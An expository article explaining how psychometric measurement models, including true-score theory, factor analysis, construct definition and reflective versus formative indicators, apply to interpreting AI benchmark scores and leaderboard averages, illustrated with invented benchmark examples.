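# Latent-Construct Measurement Models and What AI Benchmark Scores Measure

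## How a measurement model separates an ability from a score

In psychology, a measurement model is a set of equations that connects observable scores with an attribute that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence, anxiety or mathematical ability. Psychometrics, the field that develops these equations, applied them to people for most of its history. In the 2020s researchers began to apply them to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. This was a small change because AI developers already tested their systems much as schools test pupils, by setting questions, marking the answers and treating the marks as evidence of what the test-taker could do.

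An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and each question or task in it is called an item. MMLU-Pro, for example, has 12,257 multiple-choice items in 14 subject areas, and a language model's score is the share it answers correctly. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), describes the raw results of any benchmark as a table with a row for each system, a column for each item, and an entry for how that system did on that item. A system's score is usually the average of its row.

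Sometimes the test-taker in a row is a language model together with a scaffold, the program that governs how the model searches, uses tools and recovers from errors. This is the case on SWE-bench, whose items are real problem reports from software projects, so part of the score is due to the scaffold. Scores can also depend on how the task is worded. *Data*, a chapter in the textbook's current online edition, gives the example of BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark with two prompt formats. The same language model gets different scores on the same problems, depending on the format.

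Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers have little interest in any particular mathematics benchmark. They want to know whether a system can do mathematics, because it needs that ability to file a tax return, price an insurance policy or teach a child. A benchmark score is a proxy for the ability, and sometimes a poor one. A language model may have been trained on the test questions, and answer keys contain mistakes. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem can also shift results drastically, even though it should make no difference.

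Truong and Koyejo use a thermometer to explain the difference between an ability and a score. The height of the mercury is a score, and people trust it as a measurement of temperature because they understand how heat makes mercury expand. There is usually no comparable account of how a language model's ability produces its benchmark score, so when one model gets 86 per cent and another gets 84, it is hard to say what the two-point difference means.

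Attempts to supply such an account go back to 1904, when Charles Spearman published two papers. According to Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, one of them split an observed score into a true score and an error. In the other, *General Intelligence*, Spearman took pupils' results in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and pitch discrimination, and argued that one common function explained why they rose and fell together. This began factor analysis, the search for a few hidden variables behind many scores. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the hidden attribute its modern name, a construct, which they defined as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. They wanted investigators to ask which constructs account for the differences in scores. Kearns credits Burnell and colleagues with the first factor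 model of language-model abilities, which they fitted in 2023 to the scores of 29 systems. A year later, Ilić and Gignac fitted one to the scores of 591. By June 2026, Truong and Koyejo had organised their textbook around the premise that evaluating an AI system means inferring hidden properties from observed responses.

### True score and error

The older of the two equations belongs to what psychologists now call classical test theory:

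X = T + E

X is the score a test-taker actually gets, T is the true score and E is the error. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, defines the true score as the expected value of the observed score for one individual. If the same person could take the same test infinitely many times, with no attempt influencing the next, their average score would be T. E is the difference between T and the score on any one occasion.

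With people this remains a thought experiment, since they get tired and remember the questions. We can come close to running it with language models, because each attempt can start with no memory of the last. Suppose a language model takes a 100-item mathematics benchmark many times and its average settles at 72. Its true score, T, is 72, and on a run where it got 74 the error was +2. The errors average out to zero because T is defined as the average score over repeated attempts. The claim that errors on two different tests are unrelated is a separate assumption and could be false.

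Developers can also set a language model always to choose its most probable next word, and its answers are then often the same on every run. If it scores 74 every time, E is zero and the true score is exactly 74, but the benchmark is still an imperfect measure of mathematics. If the answer key is wrong on five items, or a third of the items were in the training data, the true score includes those effects. A true score is the expected score *on that test* under those conditions, which is different from the construct the test is meant to measure.

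### The one-factor equation

To get from a test to an ability, a researcher needs several tests and a second equation. For a set of benchmarks that are all supposed to reflect one ability, it reads:

xᵢ = νᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

xᵢ is a language model's score on benchmark i. Psychometricians call such a score an indicator, an observed quantity that serves as evidence about a hidden one. The hidden quantity is the latent variable, η (eta). Each language model has one value of η, which appears in the equation for every benchmark.

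The intercept νᵢ (nu) and the loading λᵢ (lambda) describe the benchmark and are the same for all language models. The intercept is the expected score of a language model whose η is zero. The loading is the number of points by which the expected score rises when η rises by one unit. The error term εᵢ (epsilon) is the difference between a language model's actual score on the benchmark and the score expected from its η.

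η has no natural unit, so the researcher has to choose one. Bollen describes two common ways to do this. The first gives η the units of one benchmark by setting that benchmark's loading to one and its intercept to zero. The second sets the mean of η to zero and its variance to one, so a language model with η = 1 is one standard deviation above the average of the group tested.

Suppose a benchmark has an intercept of 60 per cent and a loading of 13.5 points. A language model with η = 1 should score 73.5. If it scores 78 instead, its ε is 4.5. If scores on this benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points across all the language models that took it, the standardised loading is 13.5 divided by 15, or 0.9, which is also the correlation between the benchmark and η. Standardised loadings are easier to compare because they do not depend on whether a benchmark is scored in percentages or in points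 out of forty.

Bollen divides the term ε into random measurement error and a specific component that systematically affects only this test. On a mathematics benchmark that requires answers in an unusual notation, the specific component might be familiarity with the notation. A language model that handles the notation well will benefit on every run of that benchmark, but not on other tests.

Familiarity with the notation is stable, so the classical equation includes it in the true score, T. The factor equation puts it in ε instead, because it is not part of the mathematical ability that η represents. Averaging a thousand runs of the benchmark would remove the random error but not the effect of this familiarity.

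### Four invented benchmarks

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that several hundred language models have taken four mathematics benchmarks, A, B, C and D, and that one latent variable lies behind all four, with standardised loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Every score has a mean of zero and a variance of one, so the intercepts drop out. Because η and ε are uncorrelated, the variance of a score is the sum of two pieces:

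1 = λᵢ² + variance of εᵢ

The first piece is the variance that a benchmark owes to η and so shares with the other three. The second is everything else.

| Benchmark | Loading | Shared part | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Benchmark D has a loading of 0.6, and squaring it gives the share of the differences between language models' scores on D that comes from the ability the four benchmarks have in common. That share is 36%, so almost two thirds of the differences come from something else. Even on C, the shared part is slightly less than half.

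The leftover parts of the scores can put a weaker model ahead of a stronger one. If they follow a normal distribution, a language model of average ability (η = 0) will outscore one that is a standard deviation higher (η = 1) about 7 per cent of the time on Benchmark A and about 30 per cent of the time on Benchmark D.

Spearman squared correlations in the same way in 1904. English correlated 0.90 with general intelligence, so he gave the ratio of the common factor to the specific factor as 81 to 19. Music correlated 0.70, which gave a ratio of 49 to 51. These figures match those for Benchmarks A and C but differ slightly in meaning. Spearman had first corrected the correlations for errors of observation, so his 19 represents only the specific factor, while Benchmark A's 0.19 also includes random error.

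How strongly the true scores correlate with η depends on how much of "the rest" is random error. If all of D's 0.64 were random error, averaging over many runs would remove it, and the true scores would correlate perfectly with η. If instead each language model in the example gave the same answers on every run, none of the 0.64 would be random. A single run would then give each model's true score exactly, but the true scores would share only 0.36 of their variance with η.

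The shares in the table also depend on who took the tests. If removing the weakest and strongest language models halves the variance of η while the leftover parts stay the same, the shared part of A drops from 81 to 68 per cent of the total, and that of D from 36 to 22, even though the benchmarks haven't changed. With people, a tester can at least try to sample from a known population. Truong and Koyejo call the "population" of AI models arbitrary, since it consists of whichever models researchers chose to evaluate.

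### What the equation assumes

The loadings in the example were given. Fitting the equation to real benchmark scores relies on three assumptions, and the calculation can still produce a result when any of them is false.

The scores must depend on the latent variable, not the other way round. If the equation describes the four benchmarks correctly, improving a language model's mathematical ability will raise all four scores, A's the most and D's the least. Bollen treats tests of quantitative reasoning this way, as effects of the ability. But some latent variables are made up of their indicators. Time spent in social interaction, for example, is the sum of time spent with friends, family and colleagues, and it would be odd to say that the total causes the parts. "Mathematical ability" might also be a total, a convenient label for algebra, geometry and statistics combined.

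The errors must also be independent of one another. Among language models with the same η, the score on A should not help predict the score on B. Psychometricians call this local independence. It fails if A and B both include problems from the same competition archive and some of the language models were trained on that archive, because those models will do well on both for a reason unrelated to ability. An analyst who fits the one-factor equation anyway will tend to mistake the extra agreement for η. Kearns suggests that with enough separate benchmarks the faults of each should average out, by the law of large numbers. This is true of faults peculiar to one benchmark, but not of a fault they all share.

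Finally, the latent variable must be the attribute that the researcher names. The equation defines η only as whatever the four scores have in common, which could be mathematical ability, skill at following long instructions, or some blend. Spearman was careful about this at first, writing that finding out what the common element was would be "a later and very different task" from showing that it existed. With language models, the common element could also be the system's size, a possibility that doesn't arise in human testing. Kearns found that the factors researchers extract from benchmark scores often stand in for size, which is the number of adjustable values inside a system and is chosen by its developers before it is tested.

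## From a disputed concept to a defined construct

Researchers have to define mathematical ability before they can say whether η is that ability. Political scientists face the same problem with democracy. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguished four levels that researchers often conflate. The top level, the background concept, is everything people associate with a word. The second, the systematized concept, is one meaning that a researcher has chosen and defined. The third is a procedure for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores.

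For language models, the background concept might be reasoning in the everyday sense. A stated definition makes it a construct, a benchmark is the scoring procedure, and the percentages that systems get are the scores.

Adcock and Collier imagine a study that gives Mexico before 2000 a democracy score of 5 out of 10. A critic might think the study misapplied its own definition, for instance by counting a rigged election as fair. Or the critic might reject the definition because it covers elections but not economic equality. Adcock and Collier treat only the first complaint as one about measurement validity. The second complaint may well be right, but better scoring won't resolve a disagreement over the definition.

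Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapted the scheme to AI. One of their examples is text that demeans social groups. A researcher first chooses which groups and which meaning of "demeaning" to consider, then lists linguistic patterns that fit, such as comparing a group to an animal. The researcher decides who will count the patterns, and with what instructions, only after completing the list. The scheme distinguishes errors in the definition, such as a list that leaves out slurs, from errors in the instrument, such as a software bug that drops one pattern from the total.

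Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go straight from a concept to a benchmark without first defining the construct. Two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, relied on crowdworkers who had only a loose definition and had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Mathematics benchmarks have a similar problem. MATH's developers describe their target in terms of "problem-solving abilities", while FrontierMath's are interested in what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A system could do well on one and badly on the other without either score being wrong.

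### Why scores cannot supply the definition

Researchers need to define a construct before they can use data to test whether scores measure it. Suppose two researchers analyze the four invented benchmarks from the previous section. One defines mathematical reasoning as reaching right answers, and the other as reaching them by valid steps. They will compute the same correlations, loadings and fit, because none of these depends on the definition. The second researcher can still deny that η is mathematical reasoning. To make progress, the researchers would need different scores, such as marks for the steps, and they would know to collect those only because they had already chosen a definition.

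Scores can show that a definition needs revising. If a researcher treats algebra and geometry as a single ability but scores on the two are unrelated, the researcher has a good reason to split them. Adcock and Collier describe a case from Central and South America, where some elected governments had little authority over the military but still scored high on democracy. Scholars responded by adding a requirement that the elected government actually be able to rule. The scores revealed a problem with the definition only because those scholars already thought that a government without that power wasn't democratic.

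The choice of definition also has limits. A researcher could define reasoning as the length of an answer and measure it with almost no error, but nobody would accept the result as a measure of reasoning.

### Definitions of reasoning and understanding

The table sets out five definitions, with what could serve as an indicator for each.

| Word | Definition | Possible indicator | Bearing of benchmark accuracy |
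|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Getting right answers to multi-step problems | Share of new problems answered correctly | Direct |
| Reasoning | Following a certain kind of process | Validity of the steps; the rule a system states; equal treatment of logically equivalent questions | Indirect, or none if the definition rules out language models by design |
| Understanding | Reliable use of information across tasks | Accuracy on reworded and unfamiliar versions | Direct, if the items vary enough |
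| Understanding | Having an internal model of the subject | Information decoded from inside the system; changed answers when researchers edit it | Indirect |
| Understanding | Conscious grasp | None that researchers agree on | None |

Under the first definition of reasoning, it doesn't matter how a system gets its answers. A program that looked them up in a stored list would count as reasoning if the list covered the problems. Many people find that unacceptable and want the definition to mention the process.

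Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, takes this view. Most definitions in the literature, Højer finds, come down to thinking about something logically and systematically. A language model is a function, κ, that takes the text so far, x, and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training pushes those probabilities towards the patterns in the training text. It doesn't force the model to treat logically equivalent questions alike. Højer proposes measuring how far a model falls short of this. If t is a rewording that preserves the logic of x, the measure is the smallest ε for which

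distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

holds for every such rewording. An ε of zero would mean that rewording never changes the model's predictions. But Højer says that even this would show only that the function is stable. What language models do is statistical inference, on this account, and no benchmark score could show otherwise.

That conclusion seems too quick, because a program that checks mathematical proofs also moves from one state to the next by a fixed function. The description therefore fits logical and non-logical processes equally well. The difference would have to lie in the function's internal structure, which Højer grants is hard to see in a language model.

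Kempt and Lavie (2026) take the opposite view in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They discuss "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps, try different routes and correct their own mistakes before answering. They accept that these systems lack common sense and do not understand what they write in any demanding sense, but still call the process reasoning because it solves problems and produces new information. Kempt and Lavie agree with Højer on much of what language models do, and much of their disagreement is over what the word "reasoning" should cover.

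Researchers can also test a process definition. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used ConceptARC, which has 480 puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three systems to state their rule along with their answer. OpenAI's o3 got up to 77.1 per cent right when the grids were written out as numbers. Human participants, who saw pictures, got 73.0 per cent.

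In one puzzle, the task was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by their code numbers and returned the second smallest. This happened to give the right answer, although the code numbers were arbitrary labels. Across the whole set, even the best systems' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's rules did. So o3 matched people if reasoning means getting right answers, but fell short if it means finding the general rule the designers intended. A system may not have used the rule it stated, but the rule and the answer agreed in over 90 per cent of the cases the researchers checked.

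Changing what counts as a success has a similar effect. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, because a solver that has really found the rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. The best system averaged 63 per cent across individual grids. When the researchers required all ten grids to be right, every system solved fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles.

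Disputes about understanding follow the same pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they often come more from different assumptions about what understanding requires than from different evidence. Behaviourists look at competent performance. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls this kind of understanding functional, meaning roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, and distinguishes it from the embodied, felt understanding that people have. Benchmarks can measure functional understanding reasonably well if they include enough unfamiliar and reworded items.

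Other researchers say that understanding requires an internal model of the subject. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2023 that language models understand the world to some extent. His main example was Othello-GPT, a system that works with moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of the board from the system's internal activity, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that editing this internal board changed its moves. This is better evidence of an internal model than a high score, since a system might score well by recalling memorised facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reserves its highest grade, principled understanding, for systems that have replaced memorised facts with a compact mechanism that connects those facts.

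An internal model may not be organised the way a test's designers expect. Mondorf and colleagues sorted their puzzles by concepts such as "inside and outside", and an independent annotator recognised the intended concept 97 per cent of the time. The systems' internal representations, however, clustered the puzzles mainly by operation, such as recolouring or moving an object. The systems had formed abstractions, but these mostly differed from the concepts used to sort the puzzles.

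Under some definitions of understanding, even a perfect score on every benchmark would not show that a system understands. If understanding requires contact with the world through perception and action, as Nguyen's third group holds, a system that handles only text fails whatever its scores. If it requires conscious grasp, there is nothing to score. *Agentic Large Language Models* says that researchers generally consider a system's reports about its own experience weak evidence, and it finds no agreed measure of consciousness inside the system either.

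### Measuring something people disagree about

The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought some disagreements over words never end, even among sensible people. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he imagines a game like skittles, played without points, in which the champion is whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and each team's supporters sincerely believe their team is the true champion. They can give good reasons, but there is no general principle for deciding between the teams.

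Gallie lists five conditions for a concept of this kind. The word must express approval of some achievement, and the achievement must have several parts. People must be able to rank those parts differently. What counts as success must be open to change with circumstances. And each side must know that others dispute its use of the word.

These conditions don't rule out confusion, since the teams might be playing different games without realising it. Gallie therefore adds two more. All sides must trace their use of the word to a shared exemplar, such as an earlier team that everyone admires, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps carry on what the exemplar achieved.

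*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that "intelligence" meets several of these conditions but leaves open whether the rival camps share an exemplar. "Reasoning" seems a fair candidate, since both sides could cite a mathematical proof or a careful legal argument as genuine reasoning. "Understanding" may be closer to confusion. In people, reliable use and conscious grasp usually occur together, so one word was usually enough. If language models have one without the other, it makes sense to use two terms. Nguyen suggests something similar for the different aspects of intelligence.

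A disputed concept can still be measured. Democracy is one of Gallie's examples, and political scientists regularly score countries on it. Adcock and Collier argue that a measure's validity depends on how the concept is defined, so the same measure may be valid under one definition and invalid under another. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs, 2019) similarly traces arguments that seem to be about how to calculate an algorithm's fairness to disagreement about what fairness is. Measurement becomes impossible only when the chosen definition gives researchers nothing to observe, as with conscious grasp at present.

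Measuring relative to a definition can mislead readers, though. A developer can define reasoning as correct answers to a certain kind of problem and show that a system scores high on it, but readers will conclude that the system reasons in the ordinary sense. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, warns that people interpret such words as they would for another person and expect many related abilities. A careful definition in the paper does little to prevent this when people read only the headline. Developers also have a reason to use a word like "reasoning", because it makes their system sound impressive.

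### When the test and the definition don't match

Once researchers have settled on a definition, they can check whether the test fits it. A test suffers from construct underrepresentation if it misses part of what the definition includes. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A language model's score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers, which can cause it trouble.

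Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite problem: scores differ for reasons unrelated to the definition. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require answers in a particular format, such as JSON. A system that solves the problem but gets the format wrong loses marks, so the score partly reflects skill at formatting. Beger and colleagues found a similar problem when they presented the ConceptARC puzzles as images. Without extra software tools, no system got more than 7 per cent right, partly because the systems misjudged the size of the grids. Yet a substantial share of the rules they stated were the intended ones, so accuracy alone would have understated their grasp of the rules.

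Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the assumption that two tests measure the same thing because they share a name. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a tool for finding benchmark items on a given topic. Its results for "solving puzzles" include a question about how many objects to the right of a pencil are not gold and a request for help with a first crossword. If two "puzzle-solving" benchmarks rank language models differently, the items may explain why. "Hallucination" is another risky label, since *Rigor in AI* (2025) lists it among the terms that researchers define in competing or even conflicting ways.

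The jangle fallacy is to assume that two tests measure different things because their names differ. Freiesleben cites a 1990 paper on human abilities by Kyllonen and Christal, "Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!" If the answer were yes, psychologists would have been giving one ability two names. Højer similarly complains that "reasoning" in language models is just a grander name for statistical inference. A benchmark developer commits the jangle fallacy by announcing a new test of "logical reasoning" that in practice measures reading comprehension.

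### How often benchmark developers define their target

To see how common these problems are, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024 and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 expert reviewers then answered a set of questions about each one. Reasoning was a popular target, at 18.5 per cent of the benchmarks.

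Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8 per cent of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the target had many possible definitions or no clear one. Together, these figures imply that only about 41 per cent of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4 per cent) offered some evidence or argument that their benchmark was valid, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

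These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When a second reviewer went over 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites the review to support its claim that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless", but the review's figures don't support so strong a claim. Bean and colleagues recorded whether developers had argued for validity, and a benchmark can be valid even if its developers never made that argument. A contested definition isn't a fault in itself either, because stating one tells readers what the score refers to. In the review, 22 per cent of developers gave no definition.

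Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark developers. The first is to define the target, if necessary by saying what it excludes (repeating memorised answers, for example, is not reasoning). Developers should measure only that target, choose items that represent the whole of it, and disclose the limits of any material they reuse. They should also check whether systems have seen the questions in training, use statistics to compare results, and study the mistakes that systems make. Finally, they should explain why the benchmark is a valid measure of its target.

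Bean and colleagues apply the advice to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics word problems. Its developers attributed its difficulty to a mixture of reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would like to know how much comes from each. Reading is part of the construct if the construct is solving school word problems, but differences in reading skill are irrelevant variance if it is logical reasoning. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but are more doubtful about it as a test of logical reasoning.

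## Indicators: signs of an ability or parts of an index

After defining a construct, researchers have to decide how the scores relate to it. A score can be a sign of the construct, as knowing a rare word is a sign of verbal ability. Or it can be one of the construct's parts, as income and education are parts of an index of social status. An average of benchmark scores looks the same in both cases, but it supports different conclusions.

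### Two directions of dependence

In a reflective model, the indicators depend on the construct:

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

This is the one-factor equation without the intercept. On a vocabulary test, η is verbal ability and xᵢ is a person's score on word i. Each word has its own equation, with its own loading and error.

In a formative model, the construct depends on the indicators:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

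One equation now covers the whole set of indicators. If η is social status and x₁ is income, the weight γ₁ (gamma) is how much status rises with each extra unit of income. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, point out that a pay rise improves a person's status and not the other way round. The last term, ζ (zeta), stands for everything else that affects status, not measurement error. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, objects that the equation has no error terms for the indicators, so it treats a reported income as exactly right.

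Many indexes leave out ζ as well:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

C, called a composite, is exactly the weighted sum of its parts, and the researcher can choose the weights. In *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, Bollen and Bauldry (2011) distinguish composite indicators from causal indicators, which belong together conceptually and affect a variable distinct from themselves.

Constructs with the same name can need different equations. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) gives three versions of social status. In a reflective model, status is an underlying position that shows in people's jobs and incomes. In a composite model, it is a score for resources. The third version combines causal and reflective indicators, treating status as a position that resources bring about and that then shows in how others see a person.

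### Telling the models apart

Reflective indicators have to correlate with each other. The correlation between two standardised indicators is the product of their loadings, so Benchmarks A and D from the invented example, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6, should correlate at 0.54. Income and education usually correlate too, but a status index built from them would work just as well if they didn't.

Strong or weak correlations alone can't settle which model is right. Edwards notes that the parts of an index can correlate by chance, and that weak correlations may only mean that the test items are badly written. Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, look for a more specific pattern. If four benchmarks A, B, C and D have one source and independent errors, multiplying the correlation of A with B by that of C with D gives the same product as the other two ways of pairing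 them. In the invented example, 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 all come to about 0.30. The parts of an index need not follow this pattern, and a clear departure from it counts against a single source with independent errors.

Some AI safety benchmarks are negatively correlated with each other. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared results on eight safety benchmarks across 134 language models. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench give higher scores for refusing harmful requests, and their scores correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. A single variable that raises all three scores could not produce these negative correlations. Strictness could, because a stricter system does better on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench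 and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, but few people would call strictness safety. A researcher can still average the three scores, since the parts of a composite don't need to correlate positively, but this relies on a judgement that both kinds of behaviour are worth having.

Dropping an indicator from a reflective model somewhat reduces precision. The best estimate of η from all four invented benchmarks correlates 0.940 with η, and the best estimate without D correlates 0.935. Dropping education from a status index changes what the index measures to something closer to wealth. Kruasom adds that whether indicators are interchangeable depends on what they mean, which a high correlation can't establish.

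When one indicator changes by itself, the other indicators stay the same under both models, but the construct changes only if the indicators are parts of an index. If someone memorises the answer to one vocabulary item, their verbal ability stays the same and the change goes into the error term, ε. If someone gets a pay rise, their status goes up because income is part of the status index.

### Training for one benchmark

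Suppose a developer copies a language model and trains the copy on thousands of problems in the style of Benchmark A. The copy's score on A rises by 0.9 standard deviations.

On a reflective reading, the effect on the other scores depends on why the copy's score on A rose. If the copy has become better at mathematics, η has risen by one unit, and the scores on B, C and D should rise by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If it has only learned A's style, the change is in A's error term, and η and the other three scores should stay the same. If it has done some of both, the other three scores should rise by smaller amounts, in the same ratio of 8 to 7 to 6. A large rise on B with none on C or D would be evidence against the measurement model.

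A formative reading makes no prediction about B, C and D. If they don't change, an equally weighted average of the four still rises by 0.225, and that increase is real by definition. Similarly, a person who gets richer without more schooling moves up the status index.

When only A improves, the scores fit both a reflective model and a composite, but the two differ on whether the thing of interest has improved. People who dismiss the gain as teaching to the test are assuming a reflective model, because a pure composite has no underlying ability that training could fail to improve.

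Experiments like this are better evidence than model fit. In *Formative and Reflective Models*, Stenner, Burdick and Stone apply the rule "no causation without manipulation" to psychological tests and complain that researchers often skip the manipulation. Such experiments are hard to do with people, but developers can train one copy of a language model and leave another unchanged.

The 8:7:6 prediction needs the extra assumption that loadings estimated from differences between language models also describe what happens inside one model as it learns. That may not hold. Borsboom and colleagues make this point about people. If 70 per cent of those at a certain level of intelligence answer an item correctly, each of them might have a 70 per cent chance, or 70 per cent might always know the answer and the rest never know it. The reflective model also assumes that indicators have no effect on one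 another, as Bollen notes in discussing local independence. If the geometry learned for A directly helps with B, B can improve without any general ability behind both.

### What a leaderboard average assumes

A leaderboard average is a composite because someone chooses the weights and adds up the scores. It can also estimate a latent variable if a reflective model is true. In the invented example, the plain average of the four scores correlates 0.92 with η. But anyone can average any set of scores, so the existence of an average is no evidence that a single ability underlies them.

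The Intelligence Index is a widely followed leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 as a weighted average of nine evaluations, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each counting for a quarter. AA-Briefcase, a set of tasks from simulated business projects, counts for 15 per cent of the total, and a test of reading long documents counts for 5 per cent. AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 open questions, contributes 10 per cent for accuracy and 5 per cent for a low rate of made-up answers. These weights are decisions about what matters, and the scores alone couldn't show whether they are right.

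Edwards shows that how much each part of an index counts depends on the spread of its scores as well as its published weight. If two uncorrelated benchmarks have equal weights but standard deviations of 20 and 5 points across language models, the first accounts for 94 per cent of the variance in their average, so it largely decides the ranking.

The choice of scale has the same effect. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, which Artificial Analysis converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points then adds 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 would double this to 1.5 points, though the official weight would still be 15 per cent.

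An average can also hide large differences between its parts. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which had an overall score of 26.0 from scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. An imaginary system that scored 26 in all four would have the same overall score. Mistral Large 4 would lead that system by 29 to 26 if knowledge work counted for 40 per cent and the rest for 20 each, but would trail it by 23 to 26 if science counted for 40 per cent instead.

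### Principal components and factors

Researchers can compute the weights from the data instead of choosing them. Principal component analysis does this, and people often confuse it with factor analysis.

Both methods start from a table of scores, B, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each language model. Kearns writes the factor model as

B = LF + E

where L holds the loadings, F holds each language model's value on each factor, and E holds whatever the factors leave unexplained in each score. Principal component analysis splits the same table differently:

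B = WT

W holds a set of weights and T holds the component scores. Nothing is left over. To simplify the data, the analyst keeps only the first few components, beginning with the one that captures the most variance. Because of how the method defines W, the equation also works in reverse:

T = WᵀB

Each component score is therefore a weighted sum of benchmark scores, which makes it a composite. No weighted sum of those scores gives F exactly, so analysts can only estimate it.

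Kearns describes principal component analysis, when people use it to find common abilities, as a factor model with E, each benchmark's own error, set to zero. Discarding the later components leaves a remainder, but the method doesn't treat it as that kind of error. If one benchmark has an odd answer format that lowers some systems' scores, the factor model can put that effect into E, whereas in principal component analysis it helps shape the components, and so the supposed abilities.

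The invented benchmarks show how much difference this makes.

| Benchmark | Correlation with η | Correlation with first component |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.73 |

D correlates more strongly with the component than with the ability because the component is calculated partly from D, including the part of D that doesn't reflect the ability. The first component captures 67 per cent of the variance in the four scores, but the ability they share accounts for only 57.5 per cent. This does little practical harm here, since the component still correlates 0.92 with η, but the harm would be greater with fewer benchmarks or lower loadings.

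The larger risk is misinterpretation. Principal component analyses of personality tests often return five components, the "Big Five". According to *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006), leading researchers described these as biological tendencies that influence behaviour. But a component is a weighted sum of test scores, so it can't cause the scores that go into it. When researchers fitted a reflective model with five factors, the data didn't support it. They blamed the method, but Borsboom thinks the fault was in how they interpreted the components.

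The same caution applies when AI researchers call components "capabilities". Ruan and colleagues used the term in 2024 for three components derived from seven benchmarks, although Kearns notes that their main goal was to predict scores on other tasks. A composite can predict scores well without causing them.

### Whether an index measures anything

Some psychometricians hold that measurement requires a reflective model, and that a composite index only summarises measurements. Borsboom and colleagues base their argument on the possibility of error. A tester who concludes that John is more intelligent than Jane can be mistaken only if there is a fact about which of them is more intelligent. A reflective model includes such a fact, their true positions on η. With a composite, the tester might record an income wrongly or add incorrectly, but once the components and the sum are correct, no further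 error is possible.

Edwards adds that a whole can't be an effect of its own parts, because cause and effect must be distinct. The formative equation also poses a practical problem, because data on income and education alone can't determine their weights in social status. The researcher has to bring in outcomes, such as health, and find the weights that predict them best. Different outcomes give different weights, and the construct changes with them. For language models, the weights that best predict success at legal work would probably differ from those for programming. Edwards recommends that researchers measure each facet with its own reflective indicators and, if the construct is only a combination, drop the construct and study the facets side by side.

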